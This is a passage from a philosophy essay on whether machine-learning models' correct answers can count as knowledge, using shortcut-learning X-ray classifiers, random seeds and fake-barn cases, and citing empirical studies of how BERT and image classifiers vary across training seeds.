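A shortcut network at the first hospital is more like the bus case than the clock case, because the marker there is good evidence. Suppose that half of the 1,000 test images come from the chest ward and that 475 of those 500 (95%) show pneumonia. The marker then supports the diagnosis more strongly than the 80% share supports the case against the bus company.

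The match is imperfect, however, because the company's share of the buses did not result from this crash, whereas pneumonia is often why a doctor sent a patient to the chest ward, and so why the marker is on the X-ray. The space above the shoulders has no such connection with Covid, so Vandenburgh's own example is a purer case of luck in the process.

Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to work out when a model can provide knowledge. On his version, a belief based on a model's answer is safe if it is true in all similar situations where the model gives that answer. It is hard to say which situations are similar, and he argues that comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor guide. If a patient had stood a few centimeters to the left for an X-ray, almost every pixel might be different, although little else in the world would be. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact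 copy of a sick patient's, the images would be identical but the situations very different.

Engineers can instead change what a model is supposed to detect and leave the background alone. Some models recognize gulls partly by the water behind them. Such a model is right about most gulls, but it might mistake a warbler in front of the same water for a gull. DeGrave and colleagues similarly tested Covid detection by combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and found worse performance on these images.

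One could test the hospital's networks by putting a chest-ward marker on a healthy patient's X-ray. A shortcut network would answer "pneumonia". This situation could easily arise, since 25 of the 500 chest-ward patients in the test images did not have pneumonia, so the network's correct answers about that ward are unsafe on Vandenburgh's version of safety. But one error in twenty is too few for veritic luck by Pritchard's 2003 definition, so the clear case of veritic luck is at the second hospital. At the first, the verdict depends on how often a method can be wrong and still produce knowledge.

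Using an irrelevant feature does not always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to determine whether a number *x* is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. The model calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, the model uses *y* but always gets *x* right. Similarly, a network that responded slightly to the ward marker would be just as safe as one that ignored it, provided the marker never changed the answer.

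Vandenburgh does not discuss seeds. He is concerned with luck that comes from the feature behind a model's answers, and a shortcut network's answers are lucky in this way whichever seed produced the network. His phrase about the belief-forming process could also cover the hip patient's diagnosis if that process includes the engineers' choice of a network by its score, because chance then decides whether the network is sound. If the process runs only from the patches on her lungs to the answer, the sound network passes his test.

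Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, place his argument beside a proposal by Buijsman that also favors the narrower view of the process. Buijsman holds that a belief-forming process need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is wide enough to make the connection between the actual input and output more than accidental. A sound network would meet this condition for most patients, whatever answers networks trained from other seeds gave.

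Some success that looks lucky may not be. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how well a large language model could choose and explain settings that make programs run faster. Its choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations. In one case its recommendation worked, but not by reducing cache misses (delays in fetching data from memory), as the model had suggested.

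Chacón Sartori calls such successes lucky, and in Sosa's terms accurate but not apt. This seems too quick, because he himself attributes them to good rules of thumb that the model learned in training. Similarly, a radiologist who is excellent at spotting pneumonia is not guessing just because she is bad at explaining how she does it.

### The network's luck and the doctor's

Vandenburgh is concerned with what a model's users can know, and users form beliefs differently from the network. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the screen and believes it is relying on whichever network the engineers installed, which they chose by its score. The sound network would have given a different answer if the hip patient's lungs had been clear. But if the engineers had used another seed, the doctor would probably have read the opposite answer and believed it, having formed her belief in the same way.

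Pritchard points out a similar ambiguity in the phrase "reliable informant", which can mean someone who has a reliable ability to find out the truth or someone on whom other people can rely. He argues that an informant can be one without being the other, so it may be inappropriate to rely on an informant whose true belief comes from a reliable ability. A sound network that nobody can tell from its shortcut siblings seems to be an informant of this kind.

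The best-known example of a real thing among look-alikes is Goldman's. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. He has excellent eyesight, and the barn is in full view. But he doesn't know that the district is full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn he points to happens to be real. Goldman thinks most of us would readily say Henry knows it is a barn, but would want to take this back on learning about the façades. He explains this by arguing that a person knows something only if he can distinguish it from the relevant alternatives. Henry could always, in principle, have been looking at a façade, but the façades in the district make that possibility relevant.

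Philosophers call this environmental luck. Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, explains it with Pritchard's example of an archer. If a gust of wind blows the archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back onto the target, luck intervenes between his skill and his success. Suppose instead there is no wind, but he has unknowingly picked the only target at the range without a force field that repels arrows. His skill takes the arrow to the target, and he is lucky only in that he could easily have aimed at a different one. Pritchard thinks this second shot is an achievement, but that Henry, who is in the same position, does not know he is looking at a barn. Pritchard concludes that environmental luck can destroy knowledge without destroying an achievement.

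Unlike Henry, a doctor learns about the patient from a source, and two other cases that Murata discusses are closer to hers. In Pritchard's case, a man whose house is on fire asks a firefighter what caused it, and she correctly tells him that it was faulty wiring. He could easily have asked one of several nearby partygoers dressed as firefighters, who would have given him a wrong answer. In Alison Hills's case, a school receives a batch of very inaccurate textbooks, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy, in which she reads that Stalin killed millions of people. Pritchard says that the man does not know what caused the fire, and Hills says that the pupil does not know why Stalin was a bad person, but both think that understanding is possible in such cases.

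The doctor with a sound network is like the pupil with the good textbook. Thirty of the hundred networks are sound, so she had a better chance than the pupil of getting a good source, but a bad one was still more likely. The comparison holds best for unusual patients. A façade fools everyone who sees it from the road, whereas a shortcut network at the first hospital gives the doctor wrong answers about only 50 patients in every 1,000. Any of the hundred networks would have given her the right answer about a typical chest-ward patient with pneumonia, but seventy would have given her the wrong answer about the woman with the broken hip.

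The network can also have environmental luck of its own, which depends on the hospital as well as the seed. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. A sound pneumonia network may likewise be lucky to be used in a hospital where few patients have other illnesses that look like pneumonia on an X-ray.

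### Doubts about the fake barns

If environmental luck doesn't prevent knowledge, the doctor may know the hip patient's diagnosis after all. Murata thinks Henry does know, and names Stephen Grimm, Amber Riaz and Sliwa as others who think such luck is compatible with knowledge. Riaz reports that her relatives and students agree. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the concept of knowledge, before philosophers reshaped it, may never have stably excluded the original case. Buckwalter, in *A Guide to Thought Experiments in Epistemology*, advises caution about such cases because people's judgments can depend on a story's wording and order, and because elaborate or outlandish details make the results less trustworthy. These are good reasons not to rely much on Henry's case alone.

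Murata also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about barns. Pritchard needs to say that the detective with the spider knows who the killer is. She would have been wrong without the clue, so he has to treat it as part of the way she formed her belief. But if evidence is part of the way a person forms a belief, then what Henry saw is part of the way he formed his. In every nearby world where he forms his belief in that way, he is looking at a real barn and is right. On this view, Henry's luck is as harmless as the detective's. The same reasoning applies to the doctor. Her belief is safe if her way of forming it includes the particular network on her screen, and unsafe if it includes only trusting a network with a good score.

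In Sosa's compromise, as Kelp reports it, Henry has animal knowledge, a belief that is true because of his ability, but lacks reflective knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires him to be right, through ability, that his first belief came from ability. The intuition that Henry does not know would then be about reflective knowledge. On this account, the doctor might have animal knowledge of the diagnosis, but she would lack reflective knowledge because she cannot tell that her network is sound.

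Kelp uses a less far-fetched case to argue that this concedes too much. Gina Gemstone, a diamond expert, is holding a handful of new fakes that only elaborate laboratory tests could distinguish from real diamonds, along with one real diamond that got in by accident. Gina has never heard of the new fakes. She picks a stone at random and happens to get the real one. She applies a test that catches every older kind of fake and concludes that the stone is real.

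Kelp assumes, as many philosophers do, that knowing something gives a person the authority to tell others about it. It would be very unwise to let Gina tell a buyer that the stone is real, so he concludes that she does not know it is real. He adds that to identify a diamond by looking at it, she has to distinguish it from the other things around her, and her test does not let her do that.

Gina's position is very close to that of the engineers, who cannot tell a sound network from a shortcut network by its score. It is also close to the doctor's, since the doctor has to tell patients what is wrong with them. Even if the doctor has animal knowledge about the hip patient, relying on her word would be as unwise as relying on Gina's. In a hospital, that matters more than anyone's verdict on Henry.

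The doctor's difficulty does not make the network any worse at reading X-rays. Pritchard compares Henry to a pianist playing in a room surrounded by water, where the walls could give way at any moment. She could not play underwater, but she is using the same ability she uses anywhere else. Likewise, a sound network reads lungs just as well whether or not its siblings rely on the marker. The luck of the seed can therefore be harmless for the network but harmful for the doctor. The seed gave the network a good way of reading X-rays, but the doctor has that network by chance and could not have told it from seventy of the others.

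A test can remove the doctor's luck without changing the network. Suppose the engineers cover the markers on the test images and discard every network whose score collapses, and the doctor relies on one of the thirty that remain. The choice of seed no longer threatens her belief in the same way, because the engineers would have rejected a shortcut network before it reached her. Her network still has the same weights as before the test and gives the same answer about the hip patient. But the engineers will run this test only if they already suspect the marker. Until then they are in Gina's position, trusting a test that cannot detect the fakes in front of them.

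## Constitutive luck: the seed settles what the network is

Even after the engineers have covered the markers and discarded the networks that used the shortcut, it is luck that the network they keep relies on the lungs, because most seeds produce one that relies on the marker. This luck concerns what the network is like rather than any particular patient or answer.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

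The idea of constitutive luck, or luck in what one is, comes from a debate about praise and blame. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel starts from the conviction that people do not deserve blame for what they cannot control, then shows how much of what we praise and blame them for is outside their control. He identifies four kinds of luck.

Resultant luck, as later writers call it, is luck in how one's actions turn out. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself for a death if a child runs into his path, but only slightly for the same neglect if no child does. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which Nagel connects with the problem of free will. Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral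 Luck*, suspects that it is simply that problem under a misleading name. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's "inclinations, capacities, and temperament".

Most of these kinds of luck have rough counterparts in the hospital. A shortcut network may be right about one patient by coincidence. A network may be used in a hospital where its weakness shows or in one where it never does, much as one person faces a moral test that another escapes. The seed acts earlier, by helping to determine which feature the network will respond to.

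Nagel's definition of constitutive luck includes capacities, so luck in having an ability is one form of it, and a defender of the capacity view need not reject the wider label. The two kinds of luck do not match exactly, because Pritchard's capacity luck also covers luck in being alive, which is hardly a matter of what kind of person one is. For the seed, though, capacity luck is the narrower term. It describes the thirty networks that learned to read lungs. Constitutive luck can be bad as well as good, so it also describes the seventy that did not, and it covers inclinations as well as abilities. An X-ray from the chest ward usually shows both the patches and the marker, and a network's tendency to rely on one of them looks more like an inclination than an ability.

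### What a network is like

Nagel's remarks on character apply well to the networks. People will condemn an envious person for what he is like, even if he congratulates his rival cordially and does nothing to spoil the rival's success. A shortcut network at the first hospital is in a similar position. It scores as well as a sound network, and its fault is in how it would answer if the markers changed. Engineers cover the markers to look for a fault that does not show in its record.

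The analogy also avoids the weakness of the bullet cases, where luck only preserves an ability, because the seed helps make the thing that has the ability. A person's constitution arises in much the same way. The genes and early experiences that make someone timid also help make him the person he is, rather than altering a neutral temperament he already had.

This is the best reason for calling the seed constitutive luck, but it is also what some philosophers find incoherent in the whole idea.

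### A lottery without a player

Rescher (1994), in *Luck and the Enigmas of Fate*, separates luck from fortune. A traveler who can afford to fly first class is fortunate, while one whom the airline moves up from coach for its own convenience is lucky, because he got the better seat by chance. Rescher counts a good disposition or a talent for mathematics as fortune. He argues that such traits are part of what makes a person the individual she is, and that chance did not add them to somebody who already existed. Someone playing a game of chance exists before the draw, but no one exists before receiving her own constitution. As Rescher wrote in 1995, "One has to be there to be lucky" (quoted in *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck*).

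Susan Hurley raised the same difficulty in political philosophy, against John Rawls's idea that talents and handicaps are distributed by a "natural lottery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* explains that when we call a lottery winner lucky, we compare an outcome in which she wins with one in which she loses, and she exists in both. That comparison fails if the prize is an essential property, one she could not exist without, because a different draw would have produced someone else or nobody. To keep the lottery picture, we would have to imagine bare selves who exist before they have any properties and receive them in the draw.

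The same objection applies to the X-ray readers. A different seed would have given different weights from the start. If the result would have been a different network, then the sound network was never at risk of getting a bad seed, so it was not lucky to avoid one. The seventy shortcut networks are separate networks, not unlucky versions of the other thirty, just as one couple's children are different people from their neighbors' children.

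Hurley suggested replacing lottery luck with thin luck. According to *Luck and the domain of distributive justice* (Schwartz, 2010), something is a matter of thin luck for a person if she is not responsible for it, which requires no draw and so might cover essential properties. Schwartz denies that it does, arguing that it is wrong to describe people as not responsible for their essential properties. For networks, the simpler problem is that thin luck is too broad to isolate what the seed contributes. On most views a network isn't responsible for anything, so its seed, its training images and the number of its weights would all be thin luck, as would features that every one of the hundred seeds would have produced.

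### Taking traits one at a time

Andrew Latus defended constitutive luck against Hurley and Rescher with a general account of luck, on which luck involves chance, value and a lack of control. Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, reports that Latus uses such conditions to explain even luck in traits that a person could not easily have lacked, where the element of chance is that the trait is relatively uncommon. A woman with a rare talent for mathematics meets all the conditions, because the talent is valuable to her, she did not choose it, and few people have it. She can meet them without having existed before she had the talent.

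Diamantis (2021), in *The Moral Irrelevance of Constitutive Luck*, adopts another part of the reply by considering traits one by one. A man who is unkind, though not essentially so, can wish he were kinder or even try to become so. Neither would make sense unless the same man could have been kinder. Diamantis concedes that talk of luck may still be incoherent for essential traits and for the sum of a person's traits.

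The strength of the objection depends on which traits are essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Michael Zimmerman accepts that some features of a person's constitution are essential but denies that timidity is one of them. A network's reliance on the marker seems more like timidity than like parentage. If engineers trained a finished shortcut network further on X-rays without markers until it relied on the lungs, they would probably say that they had corrected it, not that they had destroyed it and created another. If so, the same network could have been sound, and we can compare the two outcomes as we do for the lottery winner.

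The value condition on luck is hard to apply to a network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* points out that a dog can be lucky to survive a rockfall because it has an interest in surviving. A car can be called lucky only because its owner cares what happens to it. Unless networks have interests, the hospital's network is like the car, and a good seed is lucky for the engineers, doctors and patients.

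Attributing the luck to the engineers would also be coherent, because they existed before they typed the seed and could have ended up with either kind of network. *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck* describes an uncomfortable counterpart in human life. If a child's genetic disease cannot be bad luck for the child, because she did not exist before her genes were drawn, it could still be bad luck for her parents. That sounds wrong, since the child is the one who suffers, but the same reasoning sounds quite reasonable when applied to a network and its engineers.

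The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an event that is lucky for someone from one that is simply a matter of luck, as people say of the discovery of Pluto. In that second sense, the network's soundness can be a matter of luck whether or not the network had anything to gain.

An example from Diamantis shows why it matters who gains and how much. One game pays $6 if a six-sided die lands on its one winning side, and another pays $60 if a sixty-sided die does. The average payout is $1 in both, so a player has no reason to prefer either game. If a coin toss decides which one they play, the outcome of the toss is therefore not luck on Diamantis's definition. Similarly, getting a sound network would not be luck for engineers who care only about how many answers are right at the first hospital, because both kinds of network score the same there. It would be luck if they also cared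 about something else, such as whether the network will still work when another hospital buys it. If a sound network's only advantage were that its answers count as knowledge, we would have to decide that they do before we could call the seed lucky.

### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Whether a network could have turned out otherwise depends partly on how engineers made it. So far the hospital's engineers have trained from scratch, starting with random weights. Many engineers instead use fine-tuning, in which they take a model that a company has already trained on, say, millions of ordinary photographs and continue training it on their own images. The seed then typically fixes the order of the X-rays in training and the starting weights of a small added part that turns the model's output into a diagnosis.

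In fine-tuning, the pretrained model exists before the seed is drawn. It already has weights and responds to edges, textures and shapes. If the hospital copies it a hundred times and fine-tunes each copy with a different seed, any copy could have received another copy's seed. Experiments would have to show whether the copies would end up relying on different features, but it makes sense to say that a given copy might have turned out differently.

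*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* discusses a human parallel, the identical twins Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe from Trinidad, whose parents separated shortly after their birth in 1933. Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. If a coin toss had decided which twin went with which parent, each would have been lucky or unlucky in how he developed, because each could have grown up as the other did. The article classes such luck as developmental, a variety of circumstantial luck, and reserves constitutive luck for traits essential to the person.

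On that strict usage, the seed in fine-tuning isn't constitutive luck. It resembles the toss that sends one twin to Germany, with the pretrained model in the place of the infant. We could widen the label to include such cases, as Nagel's own wording allows, and little depends on the choice. But the strict usage has an odd result for the analogy. The luck is a matter of upbringing in the cases where it is clearest that a model could have turned out otherwise. It is hardest to say who or what was lucky in the cases where the seed does most to determine what the network is.

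Training from scratch is the harder case because it is unclear what exists beforehand. The engineers have already written down an architecture, which specifies how many weights the network will have and how they connect. But all hundred networks share this architecture, so it cannot be any one of them. The computer also sets aside a block of memory for the weights before the seed fills it with numbers. This block is about as close as anything comes to a bare self, but it could hold any network of that size and is not itself a network.

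The random starting weights are a better candidate for a network's origin. Many philosophers hold that a human being's origin is essential, so that nobody could have developed from a different sperm and egg. If a network's origin is its starting weights, then a seed that set different weights would have produced a different network. The seed also fixes the order of the training examples, but that order affects a network that already exists. Engineers can separate the two effects by using one seed for the weights and another for the order. Rescher's objection would then apply to the first seed, while the effect of the second would be developmental luck.

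The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treatment of constitutive luck limits the objection further. Even if a person's origin is essential, that may not limit how well or badly her life could go. Later genetic changes could alter her, and her surroundings affect whether a given trait is a talent. The same is true of the shortcut networks. One that started with weights favoring the marker could still have become sound if the hospital's technicians had never put markers on the images. So it makes sense to call this network unlucky, but strictly speaking its bad luck was in the X-rays it was trained on, given its starting weights, much as a person's inherited intolerance does her no harm until she eats the wrong food.

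Someone might reject the idea that origins fix identity and hold instead that people's lives make them who they are, a contrast Dan-Cohen (2008) draws in *Luck and Identity*. He asks whether he could have been a physician, a sailor or a violinist instead of going to law school. If his identity is independent of his life, he could have. But if his life forms his identity, we can imagine that life being only so different before we are imagining somebody else. His main example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family for Tahiti. According to Dan-Cohen, being a painter became so central to Gauguin that he could not coherently wish he had never become one, because that would be wishing to be someone else.

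On this view, the features that training produces are part of what a network is. Training changes nearly every weight, so most changes cannot count as replacing the network, or there would be a new one after every batch. But a change from reading lungs to reading markers might be large enough. In that case, a sound network and a shortcut network could not be the same network, even if they had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the examples. Dan-Cohen allows that identity may be a matter of degree, which seems sensible for networks. Engineers who talk of correcting a shortcut network would then be right if retraining left most of its workings alone, and less clearly right if it changed nearly everything. How well the idea of constitutive luck fits would also be a matter of degree.

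### The laboratory that always types 42

All this assumes that the seed could have been different. Many programmers always use the same seed, often 42. Suppose a laboratory uses only 42, because the number is built into its software and a company rule forbids changing it. A world in which it used 43 would then be quite unlike ours. By chance 42 produces a sound network, but seventy of the other ninety-nine seeds the laboratory might have used would have produced a shortcut network.

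If luck requires that things could easily have gone otherwise, the laboratory was not lucky. Levy's theory is designed for cases like this and distinguishes two kinds of luck. Both require that the outcome matters to someone who lacks direct control over it. An event is chancy luck if it also fails to happen in enough of the nearby possible worlds, and the more important the event, the fewer such worlds are needed. Nonchancy luck replaces that requirement with a comparison between actual cases. A trait that someone could not easily have lacked is lucky in this way if it varies across a relevant group and most of the group lack it.

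Levy illustrates the comparison with intelligence. According to Hill, he counts a baby born in America with an IQ of 85 or lower as unlucky, because such a score is uncommon among babies born in Western countries. But a baby isn't lucky to be more intelligent than Levy's dog, since practically every baby is.

The laboratory lacks direct control over the network's soundness in Levy's sense, because its engineers choose the seed without knowing that it will make the network sound. The soundness could therefore be either kind of luck. It does not seem to be chancy luck, since the seed would have been 42 in every nearby world. It may be nonchancy luck, because most of the seeds that could have been used lead to shortcut networks. If ninety of the hundred seeds had led to sound networks, the laboratory's success would have been too common to count as luck, but a laboratory whose fixed seed gave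 it a shortcut network would have been unlucky.

Both verdicts are less certain than they seem. Adding one X-ray to the training collection would make the computer shuffle the whole collection differently, even with the same seed. If the network's soundness depended on that order, one patient coming in a day earlier might have changed whether the network was sound, and the luck would be chancy after all. If its soundness depended only on the starting weights, the extra X-ray would probably not matter.

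The comparison with other cases has a different weakness. Levy's group consists of people who exist, but nobody has trained the other ninety-nine networks. The laboratory's network could be compared with those of other laboratories, but those were trained on different X-rays. And if every laboratory used the same X-rays and typed 42, all their networks would be alike, and by this test none would be lucky. It is strange that a network's luck should depend on what people in other laboratories type.

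Levy can also appeal to his view that the relevant possible worlds depend on the kind of luck in question. We hold someone's circumstances fixed when we ask whether he controls what he is doing, but we let the things that formed him vary when we ask about constitutive luck. A trait can therefore be stable across one set of worlds and fragile across another. If we want to know how lucky the network was in its formation, we should consider other seeds, no matter how committed the laboratory is to using 42. This gives the natural answer, but whether the seed was luck now depends on the question we are asking, so someone with a different question can get a different answer without being wrong about the laboratory.

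A rigged lottery may be a better guide to the case. *Against Epistemic Accounts of Luck* describes Roger, who buys a ticket and believes that his chance of winning is one in a million, though his friends have rigged the draw in his favor. When he wins, he reasonably thinks he was lucky, but he is mistaken because the win was never in doubt. At most, he is lucky to have such friends. Like Roger, the laboratory's engineers think they had a chance, in their case a 30% chance of a sound network, when the result was already fixed. But Roger's friends wanted him to win, whereas nobody chose the seed 42 because it would make the network sound. Any remaining luck is that the laboratory settled on that number long ago.

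Another way to handle the case is to distinguish luck from fortune by control. On this view, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her and could easily have failed to happen, and fortunate if it matters to her and is outside her control. The laboratory would then be fortunate to have used seed 42 but not lucky, which is close to what Rescher says about a talent for mathematics. More recent thinking about luck, fortune and fate also considers whether an event came about through skill, and extends this to constitutive luck. By that standard, engineers who chose 42 after testing a hundred seeds with the markers covered differ importantly from engineers who chose it because of a joke. Both groups will get a sound network every time, but only the first will get it through their own skill.

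### Credit and knowledge

None of this yet settles whether a sound network's answers can be knowledge. Nagel asked whether people deserve praise or blame for what luck has made them. He distinguishes judging that a person is bad from judging that something is a bad thing to have in the world, and holds that only the first judgment is undermined when we find that the person had no control. Nobody blames a shortcut network for its weights. The engineers who throw it away judge it as they would a faulty thermometer, and the fact that the fault came from a seed doesn't change their judgment.

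Philosophers disagree about how constitutive luck affects credit. Levy discusses Jane, who grew up in a family of thieves, approves of stealing and takes a neighbor's wallet. He agrees that she controls what she does but thinks she is not responsible for it, because luck in her upbringing settled how she would act. Hill disagrees, citing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who by the age of five had memorized the populations, flags and capitals of more than four hundred Norwegian municipalities. Carlsen's memory was constitutive luck, and he would not have become the best player in the world without it. But other grandmasters also have exceptional memories, and Carlsen spent years learning the game, so Hill concludes that he may still deserve some credit for a brilliant move.

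Credit is easier to assign to Carlsen than to a network, because he worked at chess and the network did nothing we would ordinarily call effort. But knowledge may not depend on effort. If Carlsen remembers a town's population, he knows it whether he spent an hour learning the figure or saw it once.

Nagel compares moral luck with skepticism about knowledge. Since factors outside our control ultimately produce all our beliefs, he writes, any true ones can look like "pure biological luck rather than knowledge". In a note he says one can resist this conclusion by holding that knowledge consists of true beliefs formed in certain ways, whether or not the knower controls every part of the process. On this view, a sound network can know things although it did not choose its seed. Nagel objects that this reply does not explain why the skeptical worry seemed compelling. That is a fair objection to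 an account of skepticism, but it does not show that the view is false.

Levy thinks that constitutive luck destroys moral responsibility, but his reason for denying that Henry knows he is looking at a barn is that Henry's belief could easily have been false. By that standard, luck in a network's constitution would undermine knowledge only if it meant that the network's answers could easily have been false.

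Suppose a second laboratory has the same X-rays and software as the one that always types 42, but picks its seed by drawing a numbered ball from a bag, and draws 42. If the computers carry out the same calculations in the same order, the two finished networks will have identical weights. By Levy's definitions, only the second laboratory's luck was chancy. Yet given the X-ray of the woman with the broken hip, both networks will answer "pneumonia" because of the same patches on her lungs. Anyone who thinks the draw prevents the second network from knowing that she has pneumonia must hold that it matters how a laboratory chose its seed, even though this makes no difference to how the network reads her X-ray.

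## What changes when only the seed changes

The capacity view assumes that a good seed leaves a network with a reliable ability. This is true by stipulation in the hospital example, where thirty of the hundred networks read the lungs and read them well. A real network could perform better than those trained with other seeds and still be unreliable, in which case it would lack the ability the argument needs. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested this by training the same model many times, changing only the seed, and comparing the results.

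### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known of these experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of it for the same task. The copies began with the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

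The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." The examples came from MNLI, a large labeled collection, and every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out examples. The copies also tended to get the same examples right and wrong. On average, any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples, and all hundred were right about 6,526 and wrong about 526.

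The second test, HANS, is a set of sentence pairs that exposes three shortcuts. A model that has learned the simplest one, lexical overlap, answers that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains all the words of the second. The other two shortcuts give the same answer when the second sentence is an unbroken string of words from the first, or a complete grammatical unit of it. These shortcuts often give the right answer. "The senators were helped by the managers" contains every word of "The managers helped the senators" and does imply it. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor," although the words are the same.

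For each shortcut, HANS has pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs on which it gives the wrong one. The only possible answers are "implies" and "does not imply," so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that always followed the shortcut would score 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second.

The hundred copies did very well on the pairs where the shortcuts work. On the pairs where lexical overlap misleads, their scores ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as with the doctor and the lawyer, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Scores ranged from 4% to 76% on pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager." No copy got more than 4% of the misleading passive sentences right.

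Even the best copies scored only modestly above chance on the misleading pairs, and the average copy scored far below it. A score of 19% comes from following a rule that is wrong for these sentences, not from guessing.

The comparison with a coin slightly understates the ability of the best copies, though. Every copy scored at least 93% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer, so the copy that scored 55% on the misleading pairs averaged at least 74% over the two kinds. Tossing a coin would average 50%. The copy that scored 5% on the misleading pairs also averaged about 50%, so it could barely tell the two kinds apart. The best seed did give BERT some grasp of who did what to whom, but BERT still failed on nearly half of the pairs that required it.

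Sosa holds that a competence must make success highly likely in appropriately normal conditions, so whether this is a competence in his sense depends on which conditions are normal. Misleading pairs may be rare in MNLI, but a reader who could not tell who visited whom would often misunderstand ordinary English.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of BERT's weights reduce the training error equally well, so small accidents determine which one a copy reaches. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences and still end up with similar grammars. If that is right, a child's grasp of subjects and objects depends much less on luck than BERT's did.

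### Two groups with a soft edge

The range of scores doesn't settle whether the hundred copies were of two kinds, like the hospital's networks, or of one kind that varied by degree. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended pairs of these copies by averaging their weights in different proportions, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other. They then measured the error of each blend on ordinary MNLI examples. For some pairs the error stayed low at every proportion, but for others it rose at intermediate proportions.

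The copies fell into two groups, and blends worked well only within a group. Although the groups were identified using only ordinary MNLI examples, a copy's group predicted its HANS score well. Copies in the larger group took account of sentence structure, while copies in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

Copies in the larger group tended to rely on the shortcut about complete grammatical units, and the smaller group did better on the pairs that expose it, so the larger group should not be called sound. Copies whose seeds kept them from using one shortcut tended to use another.

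Juneja and colleagues note that copies near the edge of the better group behaved a little more like the worse group, so the division was not sharp. They also followed networks through training on another task, recognizing duplicate questions, to see whether more training would have helped. Weak networks near the edge of their group sometimes moved toward the better group, but those in the middle became more firmly part of the weak group.

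BERT processes a sentence in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues located the difference between copies inside these layers in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When the join came in the first three quarters of the layers, the combined network did almost as well on MNLI as the originals. When it came later, joining a good copy to a bad one greatly reduced accuracy, while joining two good copies or two bad ones still barely reduced it.

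Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies seem to build up the same generally useful features early on and differ in how their last layers use them. If the weak copies also had the information about grammar but made little use of it, then the seed affected something closer to an inclination than to a capacity. Nagel's definition of constitutive luck covers both inclinations and capacities, while capacity luck comfortably fits only capacities. But a defender of the capacity view can say that a reader who registers the grammar of a sentence and then ignores it is still unable to read the sentence properly. Brown and colleagues also concede in a footnote that even their "relatively successful" copies reached only about 50% on the hard pairs.

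### Pictures, eyes and skin

The same effect appeared outside language. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned thirty copies of BiT, a much larger model, varying both the seed and the method of drawing the new part's starting weights. They tested both sets on ordinary photographs, on photographs digitally damaged at the test's highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

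| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

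The standard deviation measures how far the copies' scores typically lie from their average. For ResNet-50 it was about twenty times larger on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not help to predict how well it would do on damaged ones, as every correlation was weak enough to be consistent with no relationship. The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16.0% of ordinary photographs but 50.9% of those in ObjectNet, and for BiT the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Some of that increase is expected, because networks that are often wrong have more ways to differ.

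The seed made some difference, but most of the loss in accuracy was common to all fifty models. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, while the differences between seeds were only a few points. Even an engineer with the luckiest seed would have had an unreliable classifier for pixelated photographs.

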